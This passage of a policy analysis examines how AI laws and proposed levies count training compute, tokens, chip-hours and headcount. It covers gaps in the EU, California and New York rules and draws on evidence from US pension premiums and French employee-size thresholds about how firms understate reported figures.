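| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included | No mention |
| Earlier weights (parameters) that the model builds on | Included | Included if the developer modifies a preceding model |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Left out | No mention |
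| Training reward models | Left out | No mention |
| Research that only teaches the staff something | Left out | No mention |
| Testing for safety or performance | Left out | No mention |
| Answering users' requests | No mention | No mention |

A developer that generates synthetic data must count the compute used for all the samples, including those it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count.

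Whether compute counts sometimes depends on what happens later. The compute used for an exploratory experiment does not count if the researchers only learned something from it, but it does count if the developer builds the released model on the experiment's weights. Usually only the developer will know which happened.

The hardware method also counts work that the Commission lets developers leave out. For example, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory, then compute them again. A developer may subtract that work, using another estimate of its own.

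The Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of the new version, and so responsible for it, if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it can become responsible for a much smaller change, because the cutoff is then a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for others.

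Anyone who modifies a model beyond the threshold must document their own changes, and must also notify the Commission if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. The criterion refers to "the modification" and has no rule for adding up successive ones, so several companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, without any of them becoming its provider.

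### The wording in California and New York

California's and New York's laws use almost the same wording on compute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Both require the developer to add the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" to that of the original run.

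It is not entirely clear what "material" covers. The natural reading is that all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is material, because the phrase begins with "other". Every round of fine-tuning would then count, however small. A developer close to the threshold could argue that trivial fine-tuning is not material and leave it out. Neither definition includes an estimation method or a permitted error, so developers in California and New York have even more freedom than those in the EU to choose their utilisation figure.

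Federal law might settle part of the question of what counts as compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act largely keeps the states' definition of a frontier model. Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a different bill, which would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria for substantial changes to a model. Those criteria would determine when a changed model needs new paperwork, but regulators could easily use them for counting compute too.

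### Four gaps in the definitions

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes four techniques that can make a model more capable without a matching rise in the compute that the law counts. Pistillo and Villalobos checked the techniques against the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order (since revoked) and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Commission's guidelines all came after their analysis.

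Lawmakers have since dealt most fully with the fine-tuning gap. The worry was that a developer could pre-train a model below the threshold, then fine-tune it enough to match a model above it. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They derive this figure from the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding on how a model's error falls as compute grows. They estimate from the data that the error has a standard deviation of about 1%, so they require a 2% improvement to be confident that it is real. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

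The EU, California and New York all count the developer's own fine-tuning, however small. A model with 0.95 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and 0.10 × 10^26 of fine-tuning therefore has a total of 1.05 × 10^26 in California and New York, and their laws cover it. If those states used the 15% rule, the total would be 0.95 × 10^26 and the model would not be covered.

Counting everything requires honest developers to keep some records that will seldom change the answer. Pistillo and Villalobos put fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the pre-training cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.66 million for pre-training, which leaves less than 5% of the reported total for everything afterwards. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule would spare developers this record-keeping, but it would give them a second threshold to stay under.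 It also treats fine-tuning as worth about as much per operation as extra pre-training, though they mention a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. For the few large companies that the state laws cover, counting everything seems the better rule.

Reuse of other models is a harder problem. In distillation and two similar techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, an existing model (the teacher) speeds up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the new model can need up to ten times less compute than its teacher for similar capabilities. They propose that the law cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. They would also cut the threshold tenfold when a developer uses these techniques, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

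The RAISE Act that the New York State Legislature first passed came close to the teacher rule. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments removed that clause (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The Commission has from the start listed the teacher's training among the compute that developers may leave out. None of the three has adopted the tenfold cut.

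A developer might not avoid the rules by keeping its teacher model unreleased. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, imagined a company that trains a teacher with more than 10^25 FLOP, never markets it in the EU, and sells only the student there. He doubted that this would work, because the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities. The state laws are based on training, not release, so a company with enough revenue would still be liable for New York's assessment if it developed an unreleased teacher even partly in the state.

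The teacher rule could burden honest developers, because even small teams can afford to reuse models. Six people developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from OpenAI's models. A cost floor like New York's $5 million would exempt most such projects. But a developer that learns from a rival's model usually can't find out how much compute the rival used. Anthropic has said that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, according to Denain and Wu. MiniMax could hardly have reported the compute that went into Claude. The tenfold cut has a different weakness, because ten is near the top of the range of compute savings. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of only two to five times for reincarnated models that surpass the original.

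In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, which saved 20% to 76% of compute in the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. One concern was that a developer might count the original training and the expansion separately, with each below the threshold. Current law prevents this in all three places, since the Commission includes the compute used to produce any weights that a model builds on, and an expansion is very probably a "material modification" under the state laws.

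Pistillo and Villalobos were also concerned that an expanded model's total compute might stay below the threshold while the model matched one above it. They would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. No law has done this, and it would be hard to do fairly because the savings from expansion vary widely. If expansion saved a developer only 20%, a total of 5.1 × 10^25 would be equivalent to about 6.4 × 10^25 of ordinary training. The law would cover that developer but not a rival that used 9 × 10^25 on an ordinary run. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their savings figures come from experiments not designed to measure them.

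No law has addressed inference compute, which a model uses to answer requests. A developer can get better results from a smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each answer, or by having it try many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would add this equivalent to the training total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given a thousandfold increase in inference compute would count as 10^26 FLOP.

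Of the four proposals, this one would burden honest developers the most. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but inference compute can change with every request, so the same model might be over the line for one customer and under it for another. The amount of training compute that extra inference can replace also varies by task. In mathematics and coding, much larger increases in inference continue to improve results, so regulators would have to watch hundreds of much smaller models. Pistillo and Villalobos note that heavy inference makes each request expensive, which limits its use to get round the threshold. Combining models raises a similar difficulty. Harned describes six openly available models that together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark, although each was trained with less than 10^26 operations. If a developer merges the weights of several models into one, the Commission's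 guidelines require it to add up their training compute. The guidelines contain no such rule for models that stay separate and work together on an answer.

### DeepSeek and the boundary of a training run

A developer can also get a low figure by counting only some of its compute. DeepSeek's report on V3 put the cost of training at just under $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million H800 GPU hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In a caveat quoted in heise online's *DeepSeek*, the company said this covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and test experiments.

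SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, nearly 300 times the published training cost of $5.6 million. The two figures measure different things, because the servers also run a hedge fund's trading, serve DeepSeek's users, and will last for years. DeepSeek said openly what the $5.6 million covered, so it was not misreporting, but a reader could still take the figure to mean something very different.

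Denain and Wu make a fairer comparison, between spending on the final training runs of released models and all of a company's spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The sample has only three companies, and the estimates have wide error bars and cover spending rather than operations. Research probably has lower utilisation than final runs, so its share of FLOP would be smaller than its share of spending.

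Still, the boundary would greatly affect how much a developer owed under a levy. Suppose a government charged 1% of spending on training compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. It would owe about $50 million if the levy covered all of that compute and about $5 million if it covered only final runs.

Under a cost-sharing levy, the definition of compute could change which company pays most, even if the companies' activities stayed the same. Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute and MiniMax $141 million, in slightly different twelve-month periods. If the two shared a cost in proportion to those sums, Z.ai would pay about 60%. If only final training runs counted, Z.ai's base would be about $27 million and MiniMax's about $32 million, so MiniMax would pay about 55%.

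The legal definitions are much closer to DeepSeek's boundary than to a count of all the compute used in development. This is reasonable for a threshold on models, since lawmakers want to know how much compute went into a particular model. But the definitions would be a poor base for a levy on AI compute in general, because they would miss most of what a company uses in development and give the company a reason to label chip time as research.

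### Tokens and chip-hours

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by basing the levy on tokens, as H.R. 10044, the House bill described earlier, would do for some companies. Providers already count tokens to bill customers, so nobody would have to estimate utilisation.

But each developer also chooses its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and different tokenisers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. A developer whose models process 10 trillion words a year at 1.3 tokens a word would owe $130 million under a levy of one cent per thousand tokens. If its next model used a tokeniser that averaged 1.1 tokens a word, it would owe $110 million for the same text.

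Some of that drop would come from a real reduction in compute, since fewer tokens mean fewer operations. But if the provider also made the new model larger, its compute could stay the same while the levy fell. Changing the tokeniser usually means training a new model, though the big developers do that often. A law could instead charge by characters of text, which no provider can redefine. It would then need separate rules for images and sound, and for the text that some models write for themselves before answering.

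Chip-hours measure neither utilisation nor tokens. The run with 50,000 chips took 108 million chip-hours, whether the chips reached 25% or 40% of their peak. Companies that rent out chips already bill by the hour, so someone other than the developer often has a record of the chip-hours used.

The weakness of counting chip-hours is that chips differ in speed. The Commission's examples use a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second for Nvidia's A100 and 9.89 × 10^14 for the newer H100, so a developer that switched from the A100 to the H100 could do the same work in about 70% fewer chip-hours. Lawmakers could correct for this by weighting each hour by the chip's peak speed. This is the hardware formula without utilisation, and it gives 3.89 × 10^26 operations for the example. The threshold would have to rise to match, and the law would need to specify a number format for the peak.

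Under a levy on weighted chip-hours, some honest developers would pay more for the same useful work, including those with frequent breakdowns and those that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The latter would pay roughly twice the rate per operation if utilisation is at the midpoints of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. Weighting also wouldn't settle which hours belong to training. DeepSeek's figure was unclear on that point, not on its chip-hours. A levy on all of a developer's chip-hours would remove that question, but it would also charge for research and for answering users.

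That may be acceptable for dividing the cost of a regulator, and weighted chip-hours look like a firmer base than FLOP or tokens. FLOP is still closer to what lawmakers want to know when they decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. California will have to consider this choice under SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must take into account whether people other than the developer can verify which models the law covers.

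## What counts as headcount

A headcount depends on a definition of who belongs to the company and when to count them. People are still easier to count than computing operations, because the payroll department already has a list of names and nobody has to estimate utilisation.

### Four counts of one company

Imagine an AI company with these people:

- 900 employees on 31 December, 100 of them half-time. Another 250 left during the year.
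- 150 agency staff at any one time (240 different people over the year), whom the agency employs and pays.
- 3,000 freelance data labellers, who write and grade the examples that models learn from. Each works about 400 hours a year, and 1,000 are active at the end of December.
- 400 full-time engineers at a Polish subsidiary, which paid 450 people over the year.
- 1,600 members of a pension plan that came with an old electronics firm the company once bought. Only 200 of them still work for the company.

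A count of employees on a given date includes everyone with an employment contract that day, so a half-time employee counts as one person. A count of full-time equivalents adds up the hours worked and divides them by the hours in a full-time year (2,000 here). A count of everyone paid in a year includes people who left in February. A count of scheme members includes anyone to whom the scheme still owes a benefit, even someone who left decades ago.

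| Count | The company's own employees | Adding agency staff, labellers and the subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Employees on 31 December | 900 | 2,450 |
| Full-time equivalents | 850 | 2,000 |
| Everyone paid in the year | 1,150 | 4,840 |
| Members of the pension plan | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If a rule didn't define "headcount", the company could report and defend any figure from 850 to 4,840. The labellers cause most of the spread. They count as 3,000 people over the year, 1,000 on the date, 600 full-time equivalents, or zero if only employees are included.

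Full-time equivalents track the amount of work most closely, and splitting one job between two half-timers doesn't change them. But calculating them requires records of hours, which few companies keep for salaried engineers or for freelancers paid per task, while counting workers on a given date requires only a list.

American health law counts workers in two ways. Employers with at least 50 full-time workers, counting part-timers as full-time equivalents, must offer health coverage or risk a penalty. The penalty depends only on full-time employees, defined as people who average at least 30 hours a week. For 2027 it is $5,670 for each full-time employee who lacks an affordable offer and buys subsidised insurance instead, according to Mondaq's *ACA Affordability Threshold & Employer Shared Responsibility Penalties Increase For 2027*. An employer that keeps someone at 29 hours avoids the penalty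 for that person, though the hours still count towards the 50.

### Workers left off the list

Paying people in cash and never registering them is the crudest way to understate a headcount, and it is plainly misreporting. An AI developer seems very unlikely to do this with its engineers, who want payslips, shares and often visas.

Calling an employee a contractor is easier. A US employer pays 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare tax, plus unemployment insurance, but pays none of these for a contractor. If the 3,000 labellers earn $30 an hour, their pay comes to $36 million a year, and treating them as contractors saves the company about $2.75 million in Social Security and Medicare tax.

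Whether that is misreporting depends on a legal test, and the United States has several. For federal payroll taxes, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) looks at how far the company controls the way the work is done, who bears the costs and risks, and how the two sides describe and conduct the relationship. Under federal minimum-wage law, the test is whether the worker depends economically on the company or runs a separate business. California and several other states use a stricter "ABC" test, which treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that (A) the worker is free from its control, (B) the work falls outside its usual business, and (C) the worker has an independent business doing the same kind of work.

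A labeller who chooses her own hours and also works for rival developers might well count as a contractor under IRS rules. To treat her as a contractor under part B of the ABC test, the company would have to argue that preparing training data is outside its usual business, which seems hard for a company that trains models. California exempts many professions and some contracts between businesses from the test, so she wouldn't automatically be an employee there. Still, she could lawfully be left out of one headcount and included in another.

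The best-known national estimate of misclassification comes from the IRS, which examined employers' returns for 1984 and estimated that 15% of employers had misclassified a total of 3.4 million workers. A 2000 study for the Labor Department used state unemployment insurance audits and found that 10% to 30% of the audited employers had misclassified at least some workers. In 2018 New Jersey's labour department found 12,315 misclassified workers by auditing about 1% of the state's employers.

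The New Jersey figure doesn't scale up reliably to the whole state. Auditors pick some employers because they already suspect them, and large employers account for a disproportionate share of workers. Multiplying the figure by 100 would give 1.2 million people, or about a third of the state's private-sector jobs, which is hard to believe. None of these estimates is about AI developers.

A company can also move staff to a supplier. If the AI company transfers 200 support workers to an outsourcing firm, its count on 31 December drops from 900 to 700, though the same people may keep doing the same work. Under a flat charge per head, the treasury loses nothing because the supplier now pays for them. But the company gains if the law has a threshold between 700 and 900, if the supplier is abroad, or if the levy covers only AI developers.

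### A premium for each pension member

The best evidence on how employers respond to a charge per head comes from pension insurance. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a US government agency, pays pensions when a private employer's traditional plan ends without enough money. For plan years beginning in 2026, a single-employer plan pays a flat premium of $111 for each participant, up from $35 in 2012, according to PBGC's *Premium rates*. An underfunded plan also pays a variable premium of 5.2% of its unfunded vested benefits, which are the pensions members have already secured minus the assets set aside for them. Congress capped the variable premium at $751 per participant. For a plan with *N* participants and unfunded benefits of *U*,

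premium = $111 × *N* + the smaller of (5.2% × *U*) and ($751 × *N*)

PBGC's 2014 filing instructions define a participant as anyone, "whether active, inactive, retired, or deceased", to whom the plan owes benefits on the counting date. Beneficiaries don't count, so when a widow draws a survivor's pension, the total includes her late husband but not her. Changing the definition can change the levy even if employers do nothing. PBGC's *Premium Rates; Payment of Premiums* (2000) simplified and narrowed it. PBGC also sets special counting dates for some plans that split.

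An employer can lawfully shrink this count in two main ways. It can offer former staff a lump sum in place of a pension for life, and everyone who accepts leaves the plan. Or it can buy annuities, paying an insurance company to take over the monthly payments. PBGC's *Updated Analysis of Single-Employer Pension Plan Partial Risk Transfers* (2024) counts about 4.1 million participants who left plans in these ways between 2015 and 2022, 1.96 million through lump sums and 2.18 million through annuities. About 45% of the former employees offered a lump sum took it.

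The cap makes reducing the participant count attractive. A plan with 10,000 participants and $200 million of unfunded benefits would owe a variable premium of $10.4 million at 5.2%, but the cap holds it to $7.51 million, for a total bill of $8.62 million. Paying an extra $20 million into the plan doesn't change the bill, because the cap applies until the employer has paid in about $55.6 million. But if the employer uses $20 million of the plan's assets to buy annuities for 1,000 retirees whose small pensions are worth that much in total, the count falls to 9,000 and the bill drops by $862,000 a year, even though the shortfall is still $200 million.

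The American Academy of Actuaries' *Aligning the PBGC's Single-Employer Premium Structure With Its Objectives* (2024) analyzes the same incentive at 2024 rates. For a plan that expects to pay the maximum for ten years, removing one participant saves roughly $6,000 to $7,000 in future premiums. The saving doesn't depend on the size of the participant's pension, so the employer does best by removing the smallest pensions. A per-head levy on AI companies would have the same bias if it covered contractors, because a company would pay as much for a labeller working 400 hours as for a senior researcher.

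### How far premiums drove the exits

Plans at the cap remove participants more often. According to PBGC, 4.9% of them did so in 2022, compared with 1.0% of plans that paid a variable premium below the cap and 0.9% of plans that paid no variable premium. In 2017 the figures were 11.1%, 3.7% and 2.1%. This pattern is consistent with the incentive, but capped plans are also badly underfunded, and their sponsors may want to get rid of them for other reasons.

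In *The Manufactured Corridor*, an essay on PBGC's filings for 2015 to 2018, Perera (2026) notes that the association is much stronger among small plans and nearly disappears among large ones. By PBGC's count, plans with 10,000 or more participants accounted for 71% of the people removed. Of the 375,938 participants removed in 2022, only 119,292, or just under a third, belonged to capped plans. For each of the others, the employer generally saved only the flat premium of less than $100 a year, which seems a weak reason to transfer someone's pension to an insurer.

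Klingler, Sundaresan and Moran (2025), in *Corporate Pension Risk Transfers*, give premiums a larger role. They built a database of the $155 billion in obligations that US companies transferred to insurers between 2012 and 2022, and conclude that the burden of PBGC premiums drives the transfers. By their upper-bound estimate, the average sponsor that made a transfer shed 27% of its participants but only 22% of its obligations. These participants therefore had smaller pensions than average, as expected if employers were trying to cut a charge per head.

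Employers also blame premiums. Participants in research described in the Society of Actuaries' *Pension Risk Transfer* called premium increases a primary driver of the change. A study for PBGC by the consultancy Mercer, as summarised by ASPPA, an association of pension professionals, gave rising premiums and financial volatility as reasons to get out. These are the views of people who pay the premium and would like it to be lower.

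The timing doesn't show a simple link between higher premiums and departures either. Between 2015 and 2022 the flat premium rose from $57 to $88 and the cap from $418 to $598, yet the share of participants leaving in a year fell from 2.6% to 1.8%. (The 2015 figure covers about nineteen and a half months, which explains some of the drop.) Lump-sum offers fell from 960 plans to 94, while annuity purchases rose from 91 to 225. Premiums probably had more effect on which members left, and when, than on whether companies wanted out of pensions. The incentive is also at its strongest for fewer plans now. Capital Group, an investment firm, reports that far fewer can make the full saving because funding has improved, with the average ratio of assets to obligations at 100 large companies rising from about 87% in 2020 to nearly 105% in 2025.

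### Avoidance or a real reduction?

PBGC estimates that the 4.1 million departures cost it about $397 million in flat premiums for 2023, or 21% of what it collected. It warns that this overstates the loss, since many of these people would have died or otherwise left by then. Judged by the flat premium alone, the lower count is a real reduction, because PBGC no longer insures the pensions of the people who left.

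The saving on the variable premium, by contrast, is avoidance. Congress meant that premium to follow underfunding, but in the worked example it fell by a tenth while underfunding stayed at $200 million. The Academy takes much the same view, saying that employers get such savings without reducing PBGC's risk. PBGC has said that annuity purchases tend to lower its risk, because it no longer guarantees the transferred pensions. Both views can be right, because a smaller plan has less room to develop a new shortfall, but PBGC would face the same gap as before if the employer failed the next day.

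Klingler and colleagues also found that sponsors that make transfers are less likely to default than other sponsors, even after the transfers, so the pool that PBGC still insures becomes riskier as they leave. Because Congress sets the premium rates, the remaining plans don't automatically pay more, whereas they would under New York's cost-sharing levy.

The classification could also change with the law. PLANSPONSOR's *ERISA Attorneys Call for Restoration of PBGC Pension Guarantees* reports that two lawyers, Kevin O'Brien and Spencer Walters, argue that PBGC's guarantee should continue after an insurer takes over a pension. If a court agreed, PBGC would be insuring millions of people for whom nobody was paying a premium, and the lower count would no longer mean that it insured fewer people.

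One remedy is to rely less on per-person charges. The flat premium made up 43% of what PBGC collected from single-employer plans in 2021, according to the Academy, while Britain's equivalent scheme scales its comparable charge to a plan's liabilities and aims to raise only 10% of its revenue from it. If PBGC relied less on the flat premium, an employer would save very little by buying out small pensions.

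### Charging companies for cutting jobs

Under a levy on headcount, an employer pays less if it has fewer people. Several American proposals from 2026 would instead make cutting jobs costly, or at least visible. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a layoff tax, a displaced worker surcharge and a robot tax among its options for taxing employers.

The disclosure bills are further along. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. It also covers the Senate's bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a "substantial factor". The June draft of the Great American AI Act, posted by Rep. Trahan's office, has a section on disclosures under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification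 Act, the federal law that requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs.

All of this depends on establishing why a job was cut. Suppose a company cuts 300 of its 1,000 support staff in a year when it introduced AI agents, lost its biggest customer and moved some work to Manila. An investigator could read the board papers, look for budgets that replace salaries with spending on tokens, and check how many customer requests the agents handled before and after the cut. The most convincing evidence would be a comparison with a similar division that lost the same share of its business but didn't adopt the agents, and most companies won't have one. "Substantial factor" is an easier test than asking whether the cuts would have happened without AI, but an investigator and an employer can apply it to the same papers and honestly disagree.

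Employers hold nearly all the evidence about why they cut jobs, and a tax on AI layoffs would change what they want to report. At present, an executive may credit AI for cuts because investors like to hear it. If those cuts were taxed, the same executive would have a strong reason to cite another cause, such as a lost customer. Figures from a disclosure law would therefore be a poor guide to how much a layoff tax would raise.

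A company that stops replacing people who leave can lose a third of its staff in a few years without dismissing anyone. Pension rules already distinguish attrition from layoffs. Plans must tell PBGC when their count of active participants falls sharply. In September 2026 the agency temporarily waived that duty where the fall came from attrition, while keeping it for cuts with a single cause (PBGC, *What's New for Employers & Practitioners*, 2026). That is reasonable for an insurer watching for companies in trouble, but a layoff tax with the same exemption would miss every employer that let AI fill its vacancies. A Fortune commentary (2026) that opposes new AI taxes similarly argues that layoff announcements alone give a poor picture of the economy-wide labour market, because people constantly change jobs.

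A headcount can fall without anyone leaving. Mondaq's *PBGC Clarifies Reportable Event Status For Annuity Buyouts* describes a pension plan that buys annuities for all its active members, which reduces its active count by 100% even though they all stay at work. PBGC decided in June 2026 that such a purchase doesn't by itself count as a reportable cut.

Lawmakers could avoid having to determine why jobs were cut by charging for any large reduction in headcount. Unemployment insurance already comes close, because claims count towards an employer's rate whether workers lost their jobs to a machine or a recession. Such a levy would be much easier to run, and it is probably the only version an authority could enforce at scale. But it would charge companies most when their sales have collapsed.

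### The open-weight clause in H.R. 10044

H.R. 10044 taxes AI companies on the tokens or products they sell, in most cases regardless of why customers buy them. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run, often has no seller to tax. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, says that in that case the company deploying the model pays the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs".

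If an insurer installs such a model and dismisses 500 of its 2,000 claims handlers, it has clearly reduced its workforce costs. The case is harder if it keeps all 2,000 and handles twice as many claims. Its wage bill is unchanged, but its wage cost per claim has halved and it has avoided hiring another 2,000 people. A tax official might call that a reduction in workforce costs, and the insurer would reply that its spending on staff has not fallen.

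The clause could also steer companies towards open-weight models. If the insurer buys tokens from a commercial provider, the provider owes the tax whatever the tokens are for, but if the insurer runs its own copy of an open-weight model and says it wanted faster decisions, the authority has to prove otherwise.

### When agents replace the staff

Suppose the insurer replaces 300 employees, each earning $150,000, with AI agents that cost $10 million a year. Its headcount falls by 300 under every definition that counts only people at work. A levy that used headcount to measure the insurer's size would then understate the size of a business that may be growing.

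The government also loses revenue, because it taxes wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that AI threatens traditional tax bases by reducing demand for labour, and that the tax burden will have to shift elsewhere. In The American Prospect, Casar, who sponsors H.R. 10044, says the payroll tax saved on an automated job is effectively a subsidy for automation, and he wants a tax on AI to offset it.

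At the bill's opening rates, the AI tax would replace little of the lost payroll tax. The employer alone paid about $3.4 million a year in payroll tax on the 300 jobs. Osmonbekov gives the starting rates as 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever yields more, so $10 million spent on agents would bring in about $0.3 million. To match the lost payroll tax, the insurer would have to spend about 2.5 times as much on agents as it had spent on the wages, and no company would do that to save money. The bill's rates rise with unemployment, so the gap would narrow only after the jobs were gone.

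An AI developer that replaced its own staff with its own agents might owe nothing extra. Its payroll tax would fall because it would have fewer employees, and a tax on token sales would not apply to tokens it used itself. A levy on compute would cover the agents' compute only if it applied to running models as well as training them.

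## Thresholds and counting dates

How much a developer gains from a small understatement depends on which units the charge covers once the developer exceeds the threshold. Suppose a government charges $0.4 million per unit of compute, but only to developers that use more than 100 units a year. The charge could apply to all of a developer's units or only to those above 100. The table shows what a developer saves for each unit it hides if it reports exactly 100.

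| True use (units) | Bill if all units count ($ million) | Saving per hidden unit ($ million) | Bill if only units above 100 count ($ million) | Saving per hidden unit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 110 | 44.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 60.0 | 1.2 | 20.0 | 0.4 |

When the full charge applies as soon as a developer reaches the threshold, a developer at 101 units can avoid a $40.4 million bill by understating its compute by 1%. That understatement is far smaller than the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts in honest estimates.

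A levy that applies to every unit once a developer passes the threshold also changes what honest developers do. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and each unit is worth $1 million to a developer after all other costs. Using 150 units brings in $150 million minus a levy of $60 million, or $90 million, while stopping at 100 units brings in $100 million with no levy. Any developer that would otherwise have used between 100 and about 167 units earns more by stopping at 100. If the levy applies only to units above 100, each extra unit still earns $0.6 million after the levy, so developers have no reason to stop there.

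Economists call the crowding of firms just below a threshold "bunching." Bunching in reported figures looks the same whether the firms are really smaller or reported false numbers.

### The French line at 50 employees

French law has long imposed extra duties on companies that reach 50 employees, including a works council (an elected staff committee with its own budget) and a profit-sharing scheme. In tax returns for 2018, companies clustered just below that threshold, with 1,213 declaring 49 employees and only 537 declaring 50, according to *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), an evaluation for the government's policy institute.

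Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, treated the pile-up as mostly real. They had tax data on all French companies from 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimate on manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. In many countries, the number of companies falls with size in close to a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. In France, they found that the line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip up to about 58, then continues at the same slope but lower down.

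In their model, the bulge and the dip come from companies that stay small to avoid the duties. The second line is lower because larger companies bear the cost of the duties and so hire fewer people. The size of the drop implies that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on the pay of every worker in a company above the threshold. The estimated fixed cost is negative, at −0.941 of a worker's yearly pay, so the total at 50 employees is 50 × 0.023 − 0.941, or about 0.21 of a year's pay (roughly €6,700). Garicano and colleagues estimate that the whole economy loses 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

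These estimates rely on headcounts that employers reported on their own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, used social-security records for 2002 to 2015 to recalculate the same headcount, which is the number of employees on the last day of each quarter, averaged over the year. Employers file these records worker by worker. Errors in them bring heavy fines, according to Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. In the recalculated figures, the pile-up of firms at 49 employees disappears.

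Askenazy and colleagues then compared each company's declared headcount with its social-security records. Many employers of all sizes were careless, and only 10% to 20% of declared figures matched the records exactly. But the share of companies that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the 50-employee threshold. Companies with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out one person, and those with 51 to leave out two. The pattern was weaker but continued among companies more than 20 employees over the threshold. If errors in the social-security records had caused it, companies with 48 employees should have been unusually likely to declare one too many, and they weren't.

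An employer risked very little by declaring 49 employees, because the tax authority generally doesn't use the number to calculate tax and doesn't check it. The number still mattered because anyone could look it up in the company's published accounts. Outsiders couldn't work out the legal headcount, which counted full-time equivalents, without the contracts and records of hours held by the employer. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that unions and staff relied on the published number. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% where the declared headcount reached 50, but not where the recalculated full-time equivalent reached 50. The legal count was also hard to settle in court. In one dispute about profit-sharing for 2005, the two sides' auditors arrived at 50.31 and 49.98 employees for the same month, and France's highest civil court decided the case only in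 2017.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much. They pointed to the threat of fines and prison, and to 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 companies with ten or more employees. They also found signs that companies were actually adapting. Just below the threshold, investment per worker was unusually high and annual hours were about 3.6% above what they expected. But the inspectors mainly looked for unregistered workers, not wrong numbers on tax forms. Underreporting headcount also raises per-worker ratios. A company that employs 51 people and declares 49 appears to invest 4% more per worker than it does, which could explain some of the pattern.

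The two teams agree that the duties cost companies something and that managers try to avoid them. Askenazy and colleagues find that companies declaring 40 to 49 employees make about €1,100 more profit per employee than those just above the threshold, or €55,000 a year for a company of 50. They attribute about €40,000 of that to works councils and profit-sharing. Much of this €40,000 goes from owners to staff, so it isn't lost to the economy.

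They disagree about how many companies really stayed small. In the recalculated figures, companies that declared 49 employees grew as much as those that declared 50 or more. Garicano and colleagues also ran their model on social-security data, where the jump at 50 is less clear. They got a similar cost because their estimate depends mainly on the lower line among larger companies and much less on the spike at 49.

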